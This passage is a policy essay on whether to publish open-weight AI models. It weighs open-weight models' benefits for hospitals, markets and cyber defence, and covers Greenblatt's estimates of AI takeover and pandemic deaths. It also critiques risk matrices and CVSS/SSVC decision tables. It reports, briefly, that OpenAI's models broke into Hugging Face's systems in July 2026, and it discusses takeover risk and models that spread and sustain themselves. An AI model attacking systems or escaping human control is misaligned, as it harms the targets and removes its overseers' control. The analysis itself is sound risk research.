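Hospitals may want a local model so that patient records never leave the building. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) indicates how much quality they would lose by using one. On a test of cancer-treatment decisions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 and cost $20.68 to run, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 and cost $3.73. On this test, a hospital could get most of the closed model's performance from an open one.

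Many institutions would still prefer a hosted service. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that banks and hospitals need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, and a downloaded model comes with neither. Private use is therefore a strong reason for openness mainly where users have the staff and hardware to run a model, or lack a reliable internet connection.

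The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that communities in poorer countries could miss out on AI's benefits if they cannot build on existing models. Local developers can adapt open weights to languages that large companies neglect. They also keep access if a foreign government intervenes, as the US government did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They keep it because released weights cannot be recalled, which also means that a bad release cannot be undone.

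Hardware limits the benefit of openness, since a small clinic can't run a model as large as Kimi K3 on its own computers and needs a smaller model or a local hosting company. The evidence on uptake is indirect. *Beyond the Binary* cites a GitHub report that counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. This growth coincided with better open models, but it doesn't establish how much those models contributed to it.

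### What open models are worth in money

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) provides the most direct economic estimate, using price and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that handled just under 1% of paid language-model use. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens there, although they cost about six times as much as open ones on average.

Nagle and Yue looked for cases where an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks than the closed model someone was using. They estimated that switching in all such cases would save users $24.8 billion a year across the market. They also calculated the effect of moving users of open models to closed ones, and on that basis valued the existing use of open models at only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion.

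The smaller estimate is closer to the benefit of openness, because it is roughly what users would lose if they had only closed models. The larger one measures savings that users missed, perhaps because they valued reliability or found switching difficult. Both leave out fine-tuned models and the spread of knowledge from open releases, which Nagle and Yue think could be worth more than direct use.

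The smaller estimate is probably out of date. According to Taboga, the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Use of those models still nearly tripled, because total traffic grew almost eightfold.

The effect of openness on competition is harder to isolate. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that token prices began to fall faster around May 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market with a very cheap model. But OpenAI made GPT-4-level performance much cheaper in the same month, and a closed model as cheap as DeepSeek's might also have pushed prices down. Open weights add competition between hosts of the same model, which keeps its price close to the cost of running it.

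Larger figures often describe open-source software, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that such software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but acknowledges that few studies measure the economic effect of open-weight models. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) uses an estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist.

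These figures may not carry over to AI models. Programmers can read open-source code, find a fault and fix it, but nobody can read billions of weights in the same way. Seger and colleagues add that faults in models take more work to investigate and often have no simple fix. Running a large model also costs far more than running most free software.

### Defence and the Hugging Face incident

Open models can be good at defensive work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports that they matched the strongest closed models on 50 threat-detection tasks when they had enough turns to finish. One of them, GLM-5.3-flash, did so for less than a tenth of the cost. But a hosted model can do the same work if its provider allows it, so the benefit of openness depends partly on how often providers refuse.

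Hugging Face faced this problem when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading hosted models. The requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

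The team then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure. The model helped them finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The attack data and the credentials mentioned in it stayed inside the company.

This one case shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct a genuine defender during an emergency and that a self-hosted open model can do the work instead, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Commey notes that nobody has measured how long an exemption would have taken, or compared GLM 5.2 with other models on the same logs. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has AI specialists and its own computing power, and its business depends on open models. Even so, Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

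Vetted access might have solved much of the problem. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders, but only after the attack. Even with earlier access, Hugging Face would have had to send sensitive records to another company. Commey suggests two alternatives: an emergency mode for identified responders, or a private copy of an unpublished model that an operator keeps on its own systems. The private copy would also protect the data, though the copy itself could leak.

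GLM 5.2 was already public, so the incident supports keeping a capable open model available to defenders more than it supports publishing every stronger model.

### Weighing benefit against catastrophe

People who agree about the size of a benefit can still disagree about whether it could justify a severe risk. One approach is to add up all the consequences. Commey's model gives each release policy a welfare score, which has this form if benefits and harms stay constant:

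Welfare = (yearly benefit − yearly harm) ÷ discount rate − one-time loss

The discount rate makes later years count for less, and the one-time loss covers damage that arises because released weights can't be recalled. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.35, a release with a one-time loss of 10 units is worthwhile only if it brings a net gain of more than 3.5 units a year. Under this rule, any loss is acceptable if the benefit is large enough.

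Commey ran the model with 2,048 sets of assumptions. Controlled access was the best policy in 31.5% of cases when the assumed benefit was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in only 6.5% when it was in the highest. The inputs are illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities, but they show how much the best policy can depend on a benefit that nobody has measured well.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) guesses that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He estimates that the annual chance would rise by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points and that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year,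 so his total requires a larger rise or deadlier pandemics.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year amount to an annual loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts the ordinary benefits of openness are that large, and even Nagle and Yue's figure of $24.8 billion is well below that range. But Greenblatt thinks open models probably reduce a greater danger, the loss of human control over much more powerful AI. They let researchers outside AI companies study and modify capable systems, and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

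Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and suggests that takeover and other causes might kill 20% of people in expectation, or 1.6 billion of the roughly 8 billion alive. To offset one year of deaths from biological weapons, open models would need to reduce this toll by only one part in 16,000. The argument is therefore very sensitive to small effects. If open models instead raised the toll by the same fraction, perhaps by speeding up the development of more powerful AI, they would double the harm. Greenblatt acknowledges that they could have this effect, and doesn't fully justify the judgement that the overall effect is good.

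He also declines to campaign for release, because the deaths would be a great harm to accept for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He writes that a company that published such a model without an impartial outside decision would be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action". He expects open weights to do more harm than good once models can substantially speed up AI research or spread and sustain themselves without human help. Better access for outside safety researchers would also weaken his case, because they would need public weights less.

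### Catastrophe as a limit

The opposing view is that no benefit can justify more than a certain risk of catastrophe. *Beyond the Binary* comes close to this by recommending that developers open models only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate the risks effectively. Tse and colleagues, whose framework includes red lines, write that benefits don't by themselves determine whether to release a model. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the claim that benefits may outweigh the added risk of open weights, but that report makes the claim about models not capable enough to be dangerous.

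One reason for a limit is that openness may benefit some people while putting others at risk. A start-up saves money by using an open model, and the model's developer may gain customers or influence. The victims of a pandemic would include people who had never used the model, had no say in its release and could never be compensated. Commey notes that a developer may release too much when others bear the harm from misuse.

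This argument has some merit, but withholding a model can also hurt people who had no say, such as patients who miss a treatment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power. Any limit on risk also has to be above zero, since no developer can show that there is no chance of catastrophe.

Consider a model with both high benefit and high severity. Laboratories with vetted access would use it to develop vaccines that save 160,000 lives a year. Publishing the weights would save another 40,000, mostly in countries whose laboratories cannot get access. It would also add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people:

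0.002 × 30,000,000 = 60,000 expected deaths a year

Openness accounts for only 40,000 of the 200,000 lives saved. A committee that wrongly credited it with all of them would publish the weights, but one that counted only the 40,000 would keep the weights closed, whether it weighed the consequences or applied a limit.

Suppose better screening of DNA orders halves the added chance of a pandemic to 0.1 percentage points a year, or one in 1,000. Expected deaths fall to 30,000 a year, so a committee that weighs the consequences would publish, for a net gain of 10,000 lives a year. A committee that caps the added chance at, say, one in 10,000 a year would still refuse.

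The limit seems wiser here, because the gain disappears if the added chance is really 0.14 points, and nobody can estimate the chance of a pandemic that precisely. The limit helps less with Greenblatt's argument that withholding the weights might also make a catastrophe more likely, because the committee would then have to compare two catastrophic risks.

In the vaccine example, the committee could also try to reduce the need for open weights by giving more of the excluded laboratories vetted access. If that saved 30,000 of the 40,000 lives, opening the weights would save only 10,000 more. That is fewer than the 30,000 expected deaths, so under both approaches the committee would again keep the weights closed.

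## Turning four ratings into one recommendation

A combination rule turns several ratings into one recommendation. Malik and ul Haq don't give such a rule, so their matrix gives a definite recommendation for only 3 of the 81 possible sets of ratings. A committee could choose among several rules, and its choice often affects the recommendation more than any single rating does.

Numbers make the rules easier to compare. A rating scores 0 if it falls in the column that favours full release, 1 if it falls in the column for staging and 2 if it falls in the column for delay, so high public benefit scores 0. A model's scores are written in the order severity, exploitability, mitigation, benefit. For example, 2-0-0-0 describes a model that could do catastrophic harm but is hard to misuse, well defended and very valuable to the public.

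### Four possible rules

Under the **worst-column rule**, the recommendation depends only on the highest of the four ratings. Of the 81 possible sets of ratings, only 0-0-0-0 leads to full release. The 15 sets with at least one 1 but no 2 lead to staging, and the 65 with at least one 2 lead to delay. A good rating can never offset a bad one, so low public benefit is enough to delay even a harmless model.

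**Sum of points.** The committee adds the four numbers and divides the possible totals, 0 to 8, into three equal bands.

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of ratings | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

A total of 0 to 2 leads to full release (15 sets of ratings), a total of 3 to 5 leads to staged release (51 sets), and a total of 6 to 8 leads to delay (15 sets). Under this rule, a good rating on any criterion can offset a bad one on any other.

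The worst-column rule and the sum agree on only 21 of the 81 sets: 1 release, 5 staged and 15 delayed. The worst-column rule is stricter in the other 60. In four of those, including 2-0-0-0, it delays a model that the sum would release in full. Publishing the 2-0-0-0 model might be reasonable if its defences are excellent and would be reckless if they are merely adequate, but neither rule's result depends on which is true.

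Under a veto rule, one criterion can force a delay by itself, and the committee adds points in all other cases. If severity has the veto, all 27 sets with catastrophic severity lead to delay, including 17 that the sum would release or stage. In the other sets, a good rating can still offset a bad one. A narrower veto that applies only when severity is catastrophic and nobody knows of a defence would cover nine sets. The sum already delays six of those, so this veto would change three results.

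**Decision tree.** The committee asks questions in order, and each answer determines what it asks next. One possible tree, made up for illustration, works like this:

- If severity is low, release the model in full.
- If severity is medium, release it in full only if defences are ready and the public benefit is at least moderate. Otherwise, stage the release.
- If severity is high, delay the model if anyone could misuse it or if no defence is known. Otherwise, stage the release.

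Whoever draws the decision tree decides where one rating can offset another. In this tree, strong defences can offset medium severity, but no amount of public benefit can offset catastrophic severity if anyone could misuse the model.

| Rule | When a good rating can offset a bad one | Full release | Staged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst column | Never | 1 | 15 | 65 |
| Sum of points | Always | 15 | 51 | 15 |
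| Sum with a severity veto | Unless severity is high | 14 | 35 | 32 |
| Example tree | Only where the tree allows it | 33 | 33 | 15 |

These counts don't predict how often a committee would delay real models, because some sets of ratings are much more common than others.

### Why adding points assumes equal steps

Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that addition and multiplication are undefined on such a scale, because the numbers are only placeholders for words. Writing "high" as 3 and "medium" as 2 makes multiplying them look like a valid calculation.

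Suppose one model has one rating in the delay column and three in the release column (2-0-0-0), while another has two in the staging column and two in the release column (1-1-0-0). The codes 0, 1 and 2 are only one way to number the columns, since any three increasing numbers would preserve the order.

| Codes for the three columns | Total for 2-0-0-0 | Total for 1-1-0-0 | Which looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
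| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 0, 1, 3 | 3 | 2 | The model with one rating in the delay column |
| 0, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | The model with two ratings in the staging column |

The ratings are identical in each row, but the ranking depends on numbers the committee made up. By choosing 0, 1 and 2, the committee assumes that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high, and that a step in severity matters as much as a step in public benefit.

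Adding can be justified in some cases. If each step in severity multiplied the harm by ten, and each step in exploitability multiplied the number of successful attacks by ten, the sum of the two codes would count the tenfold increases in expected harm. According to Krisper, the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, similarly uses logarithmic scales to rate a hazard's severity, the driver's exposure to it and how controllable it is, then adds the ranks. Krisper still objects that the ranks are ordinal and that the cut-offs between safety levels are arbitrary.

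The disclosure matrix doesn't meet even these conditions. The step from financial fraud to bioterrorism could multiply the harm by thousands, and nothing suggests that the steps in exploitability are the same size. Public benefit is a bigger problem. A committee should subtract the benefit from the expected harm, but adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities.

Multiplying the codes would be even worse. Krisper warns that a single zero makes the whole score zero, whatever the other ratings are. A model rated 2-2-2-0 could cause catastrophic harm, is easy to misuse and has no defenses, yet it would score zero because high public benefit is coded as 0.

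### The three published cases, rescored

The rules can be tried on the three models that Malik and ul Haq rated themselves.

| Case | Ratings | Worst column | Sum of points | Example tree | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1-2-1-1 or 1-2-2-1 | Delay | 5 or 6: staged or delay | Staged | Staged release |
| Models that write exploit code | 2-2-1-1 | Delay | 6: delay | Delay | Controlled access |
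| Llama 2 | 1-2-1-0 or 2-2-1-0 | Delay | 4 or 5: staged | Staged or delay | Staged or gated release |

GPT-2 has two possible scores because "few" detection tools existed in 2019. A committee could rate that as defences still in development (1) or as practically no defence (2), and under the sum rule that choice determines whether the result is staging or delay. Llama 2 also has two possible scores, because its published severity is "medium to high", but both lead to staging under the sum rule, so a committee using that rule wouldn't need to choose between them.

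Llama 2 also shows how the matrix's confusing headings can change a recommendation. Someone who scored its high public benefit by the column headed "High" would give it 2 instead of 0, counting the benefit against release. The total would rise to 6 or 7, and the recommendation would change from staging to delay.

None of the three rules in the table reproduces all the published results, though "delay" for exploit-writing models fits Malik and ul Haq's advice to withhold the weights. Widening the staging band from 3–5 to 3–6 would match all three results, because all three models would then fall within it. But only five of the 81 possible sets of ratings would then lead to delay, and a model with catastrophic severity and no known defence could still qualify for staging.

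### Counting one fact twice

Adding points also counts the same fact twice when two criteria depend on it. For example, weak defences make a model easier to misuse, so they can raise both its exploitability and mitigation scores.

Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model that writes scam messages. Severity and public benefit are both medium. Anyone can get a copy with the refusals removed, so exploitability is high. Banks' fraud detection catches some of the scams, so the defences outside the model are rated medium. The ratings are 1-2-1-1, a total of 5, so the model gets a staged release.

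Another committee member notices that the refusals are useless and lowers the mitigation rating too. The ratings become 1-2-2-1, the total is 6, and the recommendation changes to delay, even though the committee has learned nothing new about the model. It has counted the failure of the refusals twice, once in the exploitability rating and again in the mitigation rating.

The published ratings have the same problem. Malik and ul Haq rate GPT-2's exploitability as high because it was trivial to replicate and prompt "once weights were public", and they rate Llama 2's as high because anyone with ordinary hardware could run it. Both reasons assume the developer has already published the weights, but the matrix is supposed to help the developer decide whether to publish them.

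The worst-column rule is less sensitive to this mistake, because a second 2 doesn't change the result. A committee that sums the ratings can avoid the mistake by counting each fact under only one criterion. It could rate exploitability on the assumption that attackers have removed whatever safeguards they can, and use mitigation only for the defences that remain. Or it could merge the two criteria and ask how easy misuse would be after the release, given the defences still in place.

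Scores on different criteria can also move in opposite directions. A more capable model tends to be both more dangerous and more useful, so its severity score goes up while its benefit score, which is lower for more useful models, goes down. A powerful biology model might score 2-1-1-0 and a trivial chatbot 0-1-1-2. Both total 4, so both get a staged release, although staging the chatbot protects nobody. Krisper cites the risk analyst Anthony Cox, who found that inputs related in this way can make a risk matrix worse than choosing at random.

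### A decision tree from software security

Security teams have a similar problem, because they learn of more software flaws than they can fix at once and have to decide which to fix first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score of up to 10. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, object that a severity score is not a decision. The score also looks more precise than it is. CVSS scores are meant to be accurate to within half a point, so a flaw that scores 8.9 has a substantial chance of belonging in the "critical" category, which starts at 9.0.

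Their alternative is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It takes descriptions as inputs and gives an action as its output, with no arithmetic in between. "Stakeholder-specific" means that a company that writes software and a hospital that runs it use different trees, because they have different decisions to make. The tree for organisations that run software has four inputs:

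| Input | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None known, public demonstration, active attacks |
| Exposure of the system | Small, controlled, open |
| Usefulness to an attacker | Laborious, efficient, super effective |
| Effect on people's well-being and the organisation's mission | Low, medium, high, very high |

These make 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 combinations, and the tree assigns each one of four actions: defer the fix, schedule it, do it sooner than the usual cycle, or do it immediately. Only five combinations lead to immediate action, and all five involve active attacks on openly exposed systems.

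Spring and colleagues chose deliberately which inputs could offset each other. Low exposure can offset a serious effect, because an attacker may never reach the system. But a flaw that could kill someone is urgent even if the organisation would survive it, so they combined the effects on well-being and on the organisation's mission into one input. They present their trees as hypotheses that need testing, so SSVC is better evidence that a complete table is workable than that its particular recommendations are right.

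The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon group that helps coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, now calls the scheme a decision table, which can be drawn as a tree or in other ways. CERT/CC's *Use "Decision Table" Instead of "Decision Tree"* explains that "decision tree" has another meaning in machine learning.

### What a table can do that points cannot

The US government now uses a table of this kind to set deadlines. On 10 June 2026, its cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to prioritise security updates by four factors. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* presents each factor as a two-way choice: whether attackers already use the flaw, whether people can reach the system from a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them total or only partial control. Each of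 the 16 combinations has a deadline.

Four of the 16 are enough to show that no points system could replace the table. They compare a flaw that attackers already use but can't automate, and that gives partial control, with a flaw that nobody is known to have used but that attackers could automate to gain total control.

| Can outsiders reach the system? | Flaw already in use | Automatable flaw with total control |
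|---|---|---|
| No | 14 days | 60 days |
| Yes | 14 days | 3 days |

The flaw already in use is more urgent on a system that outsiders can't reach, but the automatable flaw is more urgent on an exposed one. A points system couldn't reverse the order this way, whatever its weights, because it would add the same number of points to both flaws for exposure. The table can because it sets the deadline for each combination separately.

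In release decisions, the importance of exploitability probably depends on severity. Whether misuse takes an expert or a beginner hardly matters if a model can do only minor harm, but it might decide the recommendation if the model could help to cause a pandemic. Adding the ratings together gives exploitability the same weight in both cases.

### What a table for model release would need

CERT/CC also has a table, the *Coordinator Publication Decision*, for deciding whether to publish information about a flaw. That decision is closer to the problem of releasing a model. The table uses three inputs: whether the software's maker is working on a fix, whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and how much the announcement would add to what the public already knows. Of the 27 combinations, 14 lead to publication. If CERT/CC would be the first to publish, it always publishes, but only after any agreed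 period of secrecy ends.

An AI developer would have to adapt this table, because its first input would often favour the wrong decision. CERT/CC becomes more willing to publish when a software maker refuses to fix a flaw, since users need a warning, whereas the lack of any defence against a model's misuse is a reason to withhold its weights. The third input is worth copying because it measures only what publication adds.

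CERT/CC's *Prepare to Use SSVC* describes how to build a new table. The organisation picks one decision, lists the possible outcomes, chooses the inputs, decides what evidence will set each input, and assigns an outcome to every combination. For a model, publishing the weights and offering a public API need separate tables, or at least separate answers. The evidence has to be specific. For instance, a committee might agree to call misuse "easy" only if beginners using the model succeed in a controlled trial, with success defined in advance.

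The table also has to be small enough to use. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* suggests that a table may be too big if it averages more than 15 combinations per outcome. The disclosure matrix averages 27, and so does SSVC's own tree for organisations that run software, so this is a rough guide. Adding a yes-or-no question about whether people already have a substitute would double the matrix to 162 combinations. A table that decided only whether to publish weights could be much smaller:

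- **Severity:** minor, serious or catastrophic.
- **Ease of misuse after release, given the defences that remain:** easy or hard.
- **Equally capable open model already available:** yes or no.
- **Benefit beyond what hosted access would provide:** large or small.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations and two outcomes, an average of 12 combinations per outcome. It also avoids counting weak defences twice, because exploitability and mitigation are now one input. However, a rating of "easy" or "hard" is even coarser than a three-level rating.

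The order of the ratings settles many of the rows, whether the table has 24 or 81, so filling it in takes less work than its size suggests. CERT/CC's *Decision Points are Ordered Sets* sets out the principle that the recommended action must not become more lenient when a rating gets worse. Malik and ul Haq allow controlled access for exploit-writing models, rated 2-2-1-1. To be consistent, they couldn't delay any model rated at least as favourably on every criterion, which covers 36 of the 81 possible sets of ratings. If GPT-2 is 1-2-2-1, its staged release rules out delay for another 12. The three published cases therefore rule out delay for at least 48 sets, although the worst-column rule would delay 65 of the 81.

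Order alone doesn't determine whether 2-0-0-0 is worse than 1-1-0-0, since each is worse on one criterion. Somebody has to decide, and the decision depends partly on how much risk they will accept. CERT/CC expects organisations to differ on this and asks only that they write their choices down and apply them consistently. Letting an organisation choose for itself is easier to defend when it is deciding how quickly to patch its own computers than when it is publishing a model that could harm strangers. But a complete table at least lets outsiders point to the row they think is wrong.

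## How reliable coarse ratings are

Even a table with an action for every combination of ratings produces bad recommendations if the ratings are poor. The same rating can cover very different risks, and two careful people can rate the same risk differently. Most of the evidence comes from engineering, medicine and computer security, where people have long used risk matrices, which are tables that assign a priority to each combination of a hazard's likelihood and severity.

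### Very different risks in one box

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) used mathematical analysis to find that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks can share a rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

Suppose a committee rates the damage from misuse as medium from $1 million and high from $100 million. It rates the annual probability as medium from 1% and high from 10%. Multiplying damage by probability gives the range of expected yearly harm in each box:

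| Annual probability | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $0 to $1 million | $100,000 to $100 million | $10 million and up |
| Medium | $0 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $10 million | $1 million and up |
| Low | $0 to $10,000 | $0 to $1 million | Anything from $0 up |

The middle box covers a thousandfold range of risk. The nine boxes form 36 pairs, and only 12 of those pairs have one box where every risk is at least as large as every risk in the other. The ranges in the other 24 pairs overlap.

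The overlaps can put models in the wrong order. Misuse of Model A would do $99 million of damage and has a 9.9% chance of happening each year. Misuse of Model B would do $110 million of damage and has a 1.1% chance.

Model A: $99 million × 9.9% = $9.8 million a year

Model B: $110 million × 1.1% = $1.2 million a year

Model A rates medium for both severity and probability, while Model B rates high for severity and medium for probability. The matrix ranks B as worse, although its expected harm is about an eighth of A's. That ranking is hard to justify, even though a committee might reasonably give large losses extra weight, because B's damage is only 11% greater and A's is nine times as likely.

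Krisper repeats an example of Cox's that uses a US military safety standard. One leak releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Another releases 10 pounds once a week. Both would probably count as frequent, but the first would be rated medium and the second high, because the standard bases severity on the size of a single release. A committee that rated millions of small frauds by the loss from each one would make the same mistake.

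### How a matrix can do worse than chance

Cox's most surprising result concerns hazards that become rarer as they become more severe. AI misuse probably follows this pattern, since scams are common and engineered pandemics are not. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out Cox's example. It uses a matrix with only two levels, low and high, on each scale. A hazard that is high on both scales gets a high rating, one that is low on both gets a low rating, and the rest get medium. Frequency falls in a straight line as severity rises:

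Frequency = z − severity

Let both scales run from 0 to 1, let "high" start at 0.5, and let z be 0.75. The argument then has four steps:

1. No hazard can be high on both scales, because its severity and frequency would add up to at least 1, and they always add up to 0.75.
2. A medium hazard has one value of at least 0.5, so the other is at most 0.25. Severity times frequency is therefore at most 0.125.
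3. A low hazard has both values below 0.5, so both must be above 0.25. Their product is always more than 0.125, and reaches 0.141 when the two are equal.
4. Every low hazard is therefore a bigger risk than every medium one, and the matrix is wrong whenever it ranks one above the other.

| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.09 |
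| In between | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |
| Rare and severe | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

If severities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.75, a third of the hazards rate low and two-thirds rate medium. Two hazards chosen at random get different ratings four times in nine, and the matrix ranks all of those pairs wrongly. The other five-ninths of pairs have equal ratings, so the user must guess and is right half the time. Overall, the user ranks about 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% from tossing a coin for every pair.

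Cox chose a relationship that produces this result, so it doesn't show that matrices usually do worse than chance. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. But every real infection that the matrix rated medium was a larger risk than every one it rated low. The team found errors only after adding four artificial hazards based on a curve fitted to the data.

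Compression was a problem even in the real data, where the largest risk in the "low" category was 1,000 times the smallest. Compression also seems the more likely failure for a disclosure matrix, because its severity scale runs from minor inconvenience to catastrophe in three steps.

Better design can prevent some of the ranking errors. Cox set out conditions that a sensible matrix should meet, including that every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that explains the proof, shows that only one arrangement of a three-by-three matrix with three categories meets them all. It puts only the box that is high on both scales in the top category, the five boxes with at least one low rating in the bottom category, and the other three in the middle.

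That arrangement would be dangerous for releasing models because it puts catastrophic but unlikely misuse in the bottom category, alongside trivial risks. A 0.9% annual chance of $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $9 billion a year, yet it would share a category with a 0.9% chance of losing $100. The proof also relies on each scale having a maximum, and the disclosure matrix's severity scale has none.

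### How well people read a matrix

Cox's results would hold even if everyone used the matrix perfectly. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how well people read one, using two randomised online experiments on hypothetical flood risks with 2,699 members of the British public. Each step up either scale made a flood about five times as likely or as damaging. In the main test, people answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a flood's likelihood more.

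In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices. The second experiment had 1,273 participants and varied the scale labels, among other things. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625.

| Experiment | What people saw | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Text only | 7.21 |
| First | Standard matrix | 7.60 |
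| First | Matrix with square boxes | 7.20 |
| First | Matrix with boxes that grow along each scale | 7.75 |
| Second | Levels labelled 1 to 5 | 7.61 |
| Second | Levels labelled 1 to 625 | 10.39 |

In the first experiment, only the matrix with growing boxes did significantly better than text, and the difference was small. Changing the labels had a much larger effect, although Sutherland and colleagues had told both groups that each level was five times the one before. People could read the answers to some questions off the new labels, but the benefit remained when the researchers left those questions out. Moving the explanation of each level from a separate key onto the matrix made no clear difference overall.

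Even with the better labels, people got only 58% of the comparisons right. Experienced users might do better, but the experiments tested how people read other people's ratings, which is easier than making them. Still, the result suggests that changing the labels would be an easy improvement. If each level of severity is about 100 times worse than the last, labels of 1, 100 and 10,000 would make that much clearer than 1, 2 and 3. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers can make a rough judgement look more precise than it is.

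### Different meanings for the same word

The disclosure matrix relies on phrases such as "some expertise" and "widespread harm". Nobody seems to have measured how differently people interpret these phrases, but there is a lot of research on words for probability.

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands words such as "rare" and "common". The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. The pooled average for "rare" was 10%. European rules for drug labels define a "rare" side effect as one that affects between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients, so the pooled average was at least 100 times too high.

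Official definitions differ as well. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales. "Likely" means 66–90% on the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) scale, 66–100% on the UN climate panel's and 60–90% on NATO's. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also cites research in which people reversed the order of some terms. That is a serious problem for a low-medium-high scale, which provides only order.

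Publishing a table of definitions is of limited help because people often don't look at it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The researchers then measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. If someone took it to mean 1–15%, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

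With no definitions, the average overlap was 32%. A link to a table of definitions, or a pop-up when the reader pointed at the phrase, made little difference. Putting the numbers in brackets after the words raised the overlap to 66%. This is another reason for a committee to write an estimated range beside each severity rating rather than rely on members to remember what "high" means.

### When raters disagree with themselves

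Security professionals have precise instructions for rating software flaws with CVSS, but they still disagree. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each from a set of eight.

CVSS raters must decide whether an attack comes over a network or happens on the victim's own machine. For a flaw exploited with a malicious PDF file, about 60% of raters chose local and 40% chose network. Raters must also decide whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. They split roughly 60 to 40 on this for all five flaws the researchers examined, and one participant compared the answers to coin tosses.

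Nine months later, 59 of the participants again rated two of the flaws they had rated before. The flaws hadn't changed, but 68% of these participants gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 moved up or down a level.

People who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, though those who consulted the instructions while rating did better. About 30% had never read them. One participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to get a low final score. A release committee could likewise decide what outcome it wants and then adjust the ratings to get it.

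Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced users found difficult, so these figures probably overstate the disagreement across CVSS as a whole. The raters also typically spend about five minutes on a flaw, and a release committee would presumably take longer. But the committee's questions are much vaguer. Rating the severity of misuse means predicting what strangers will do with a new tool, rather than working out how software behaves, such as whether a victim has to click on a link.

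### The bird flu papers

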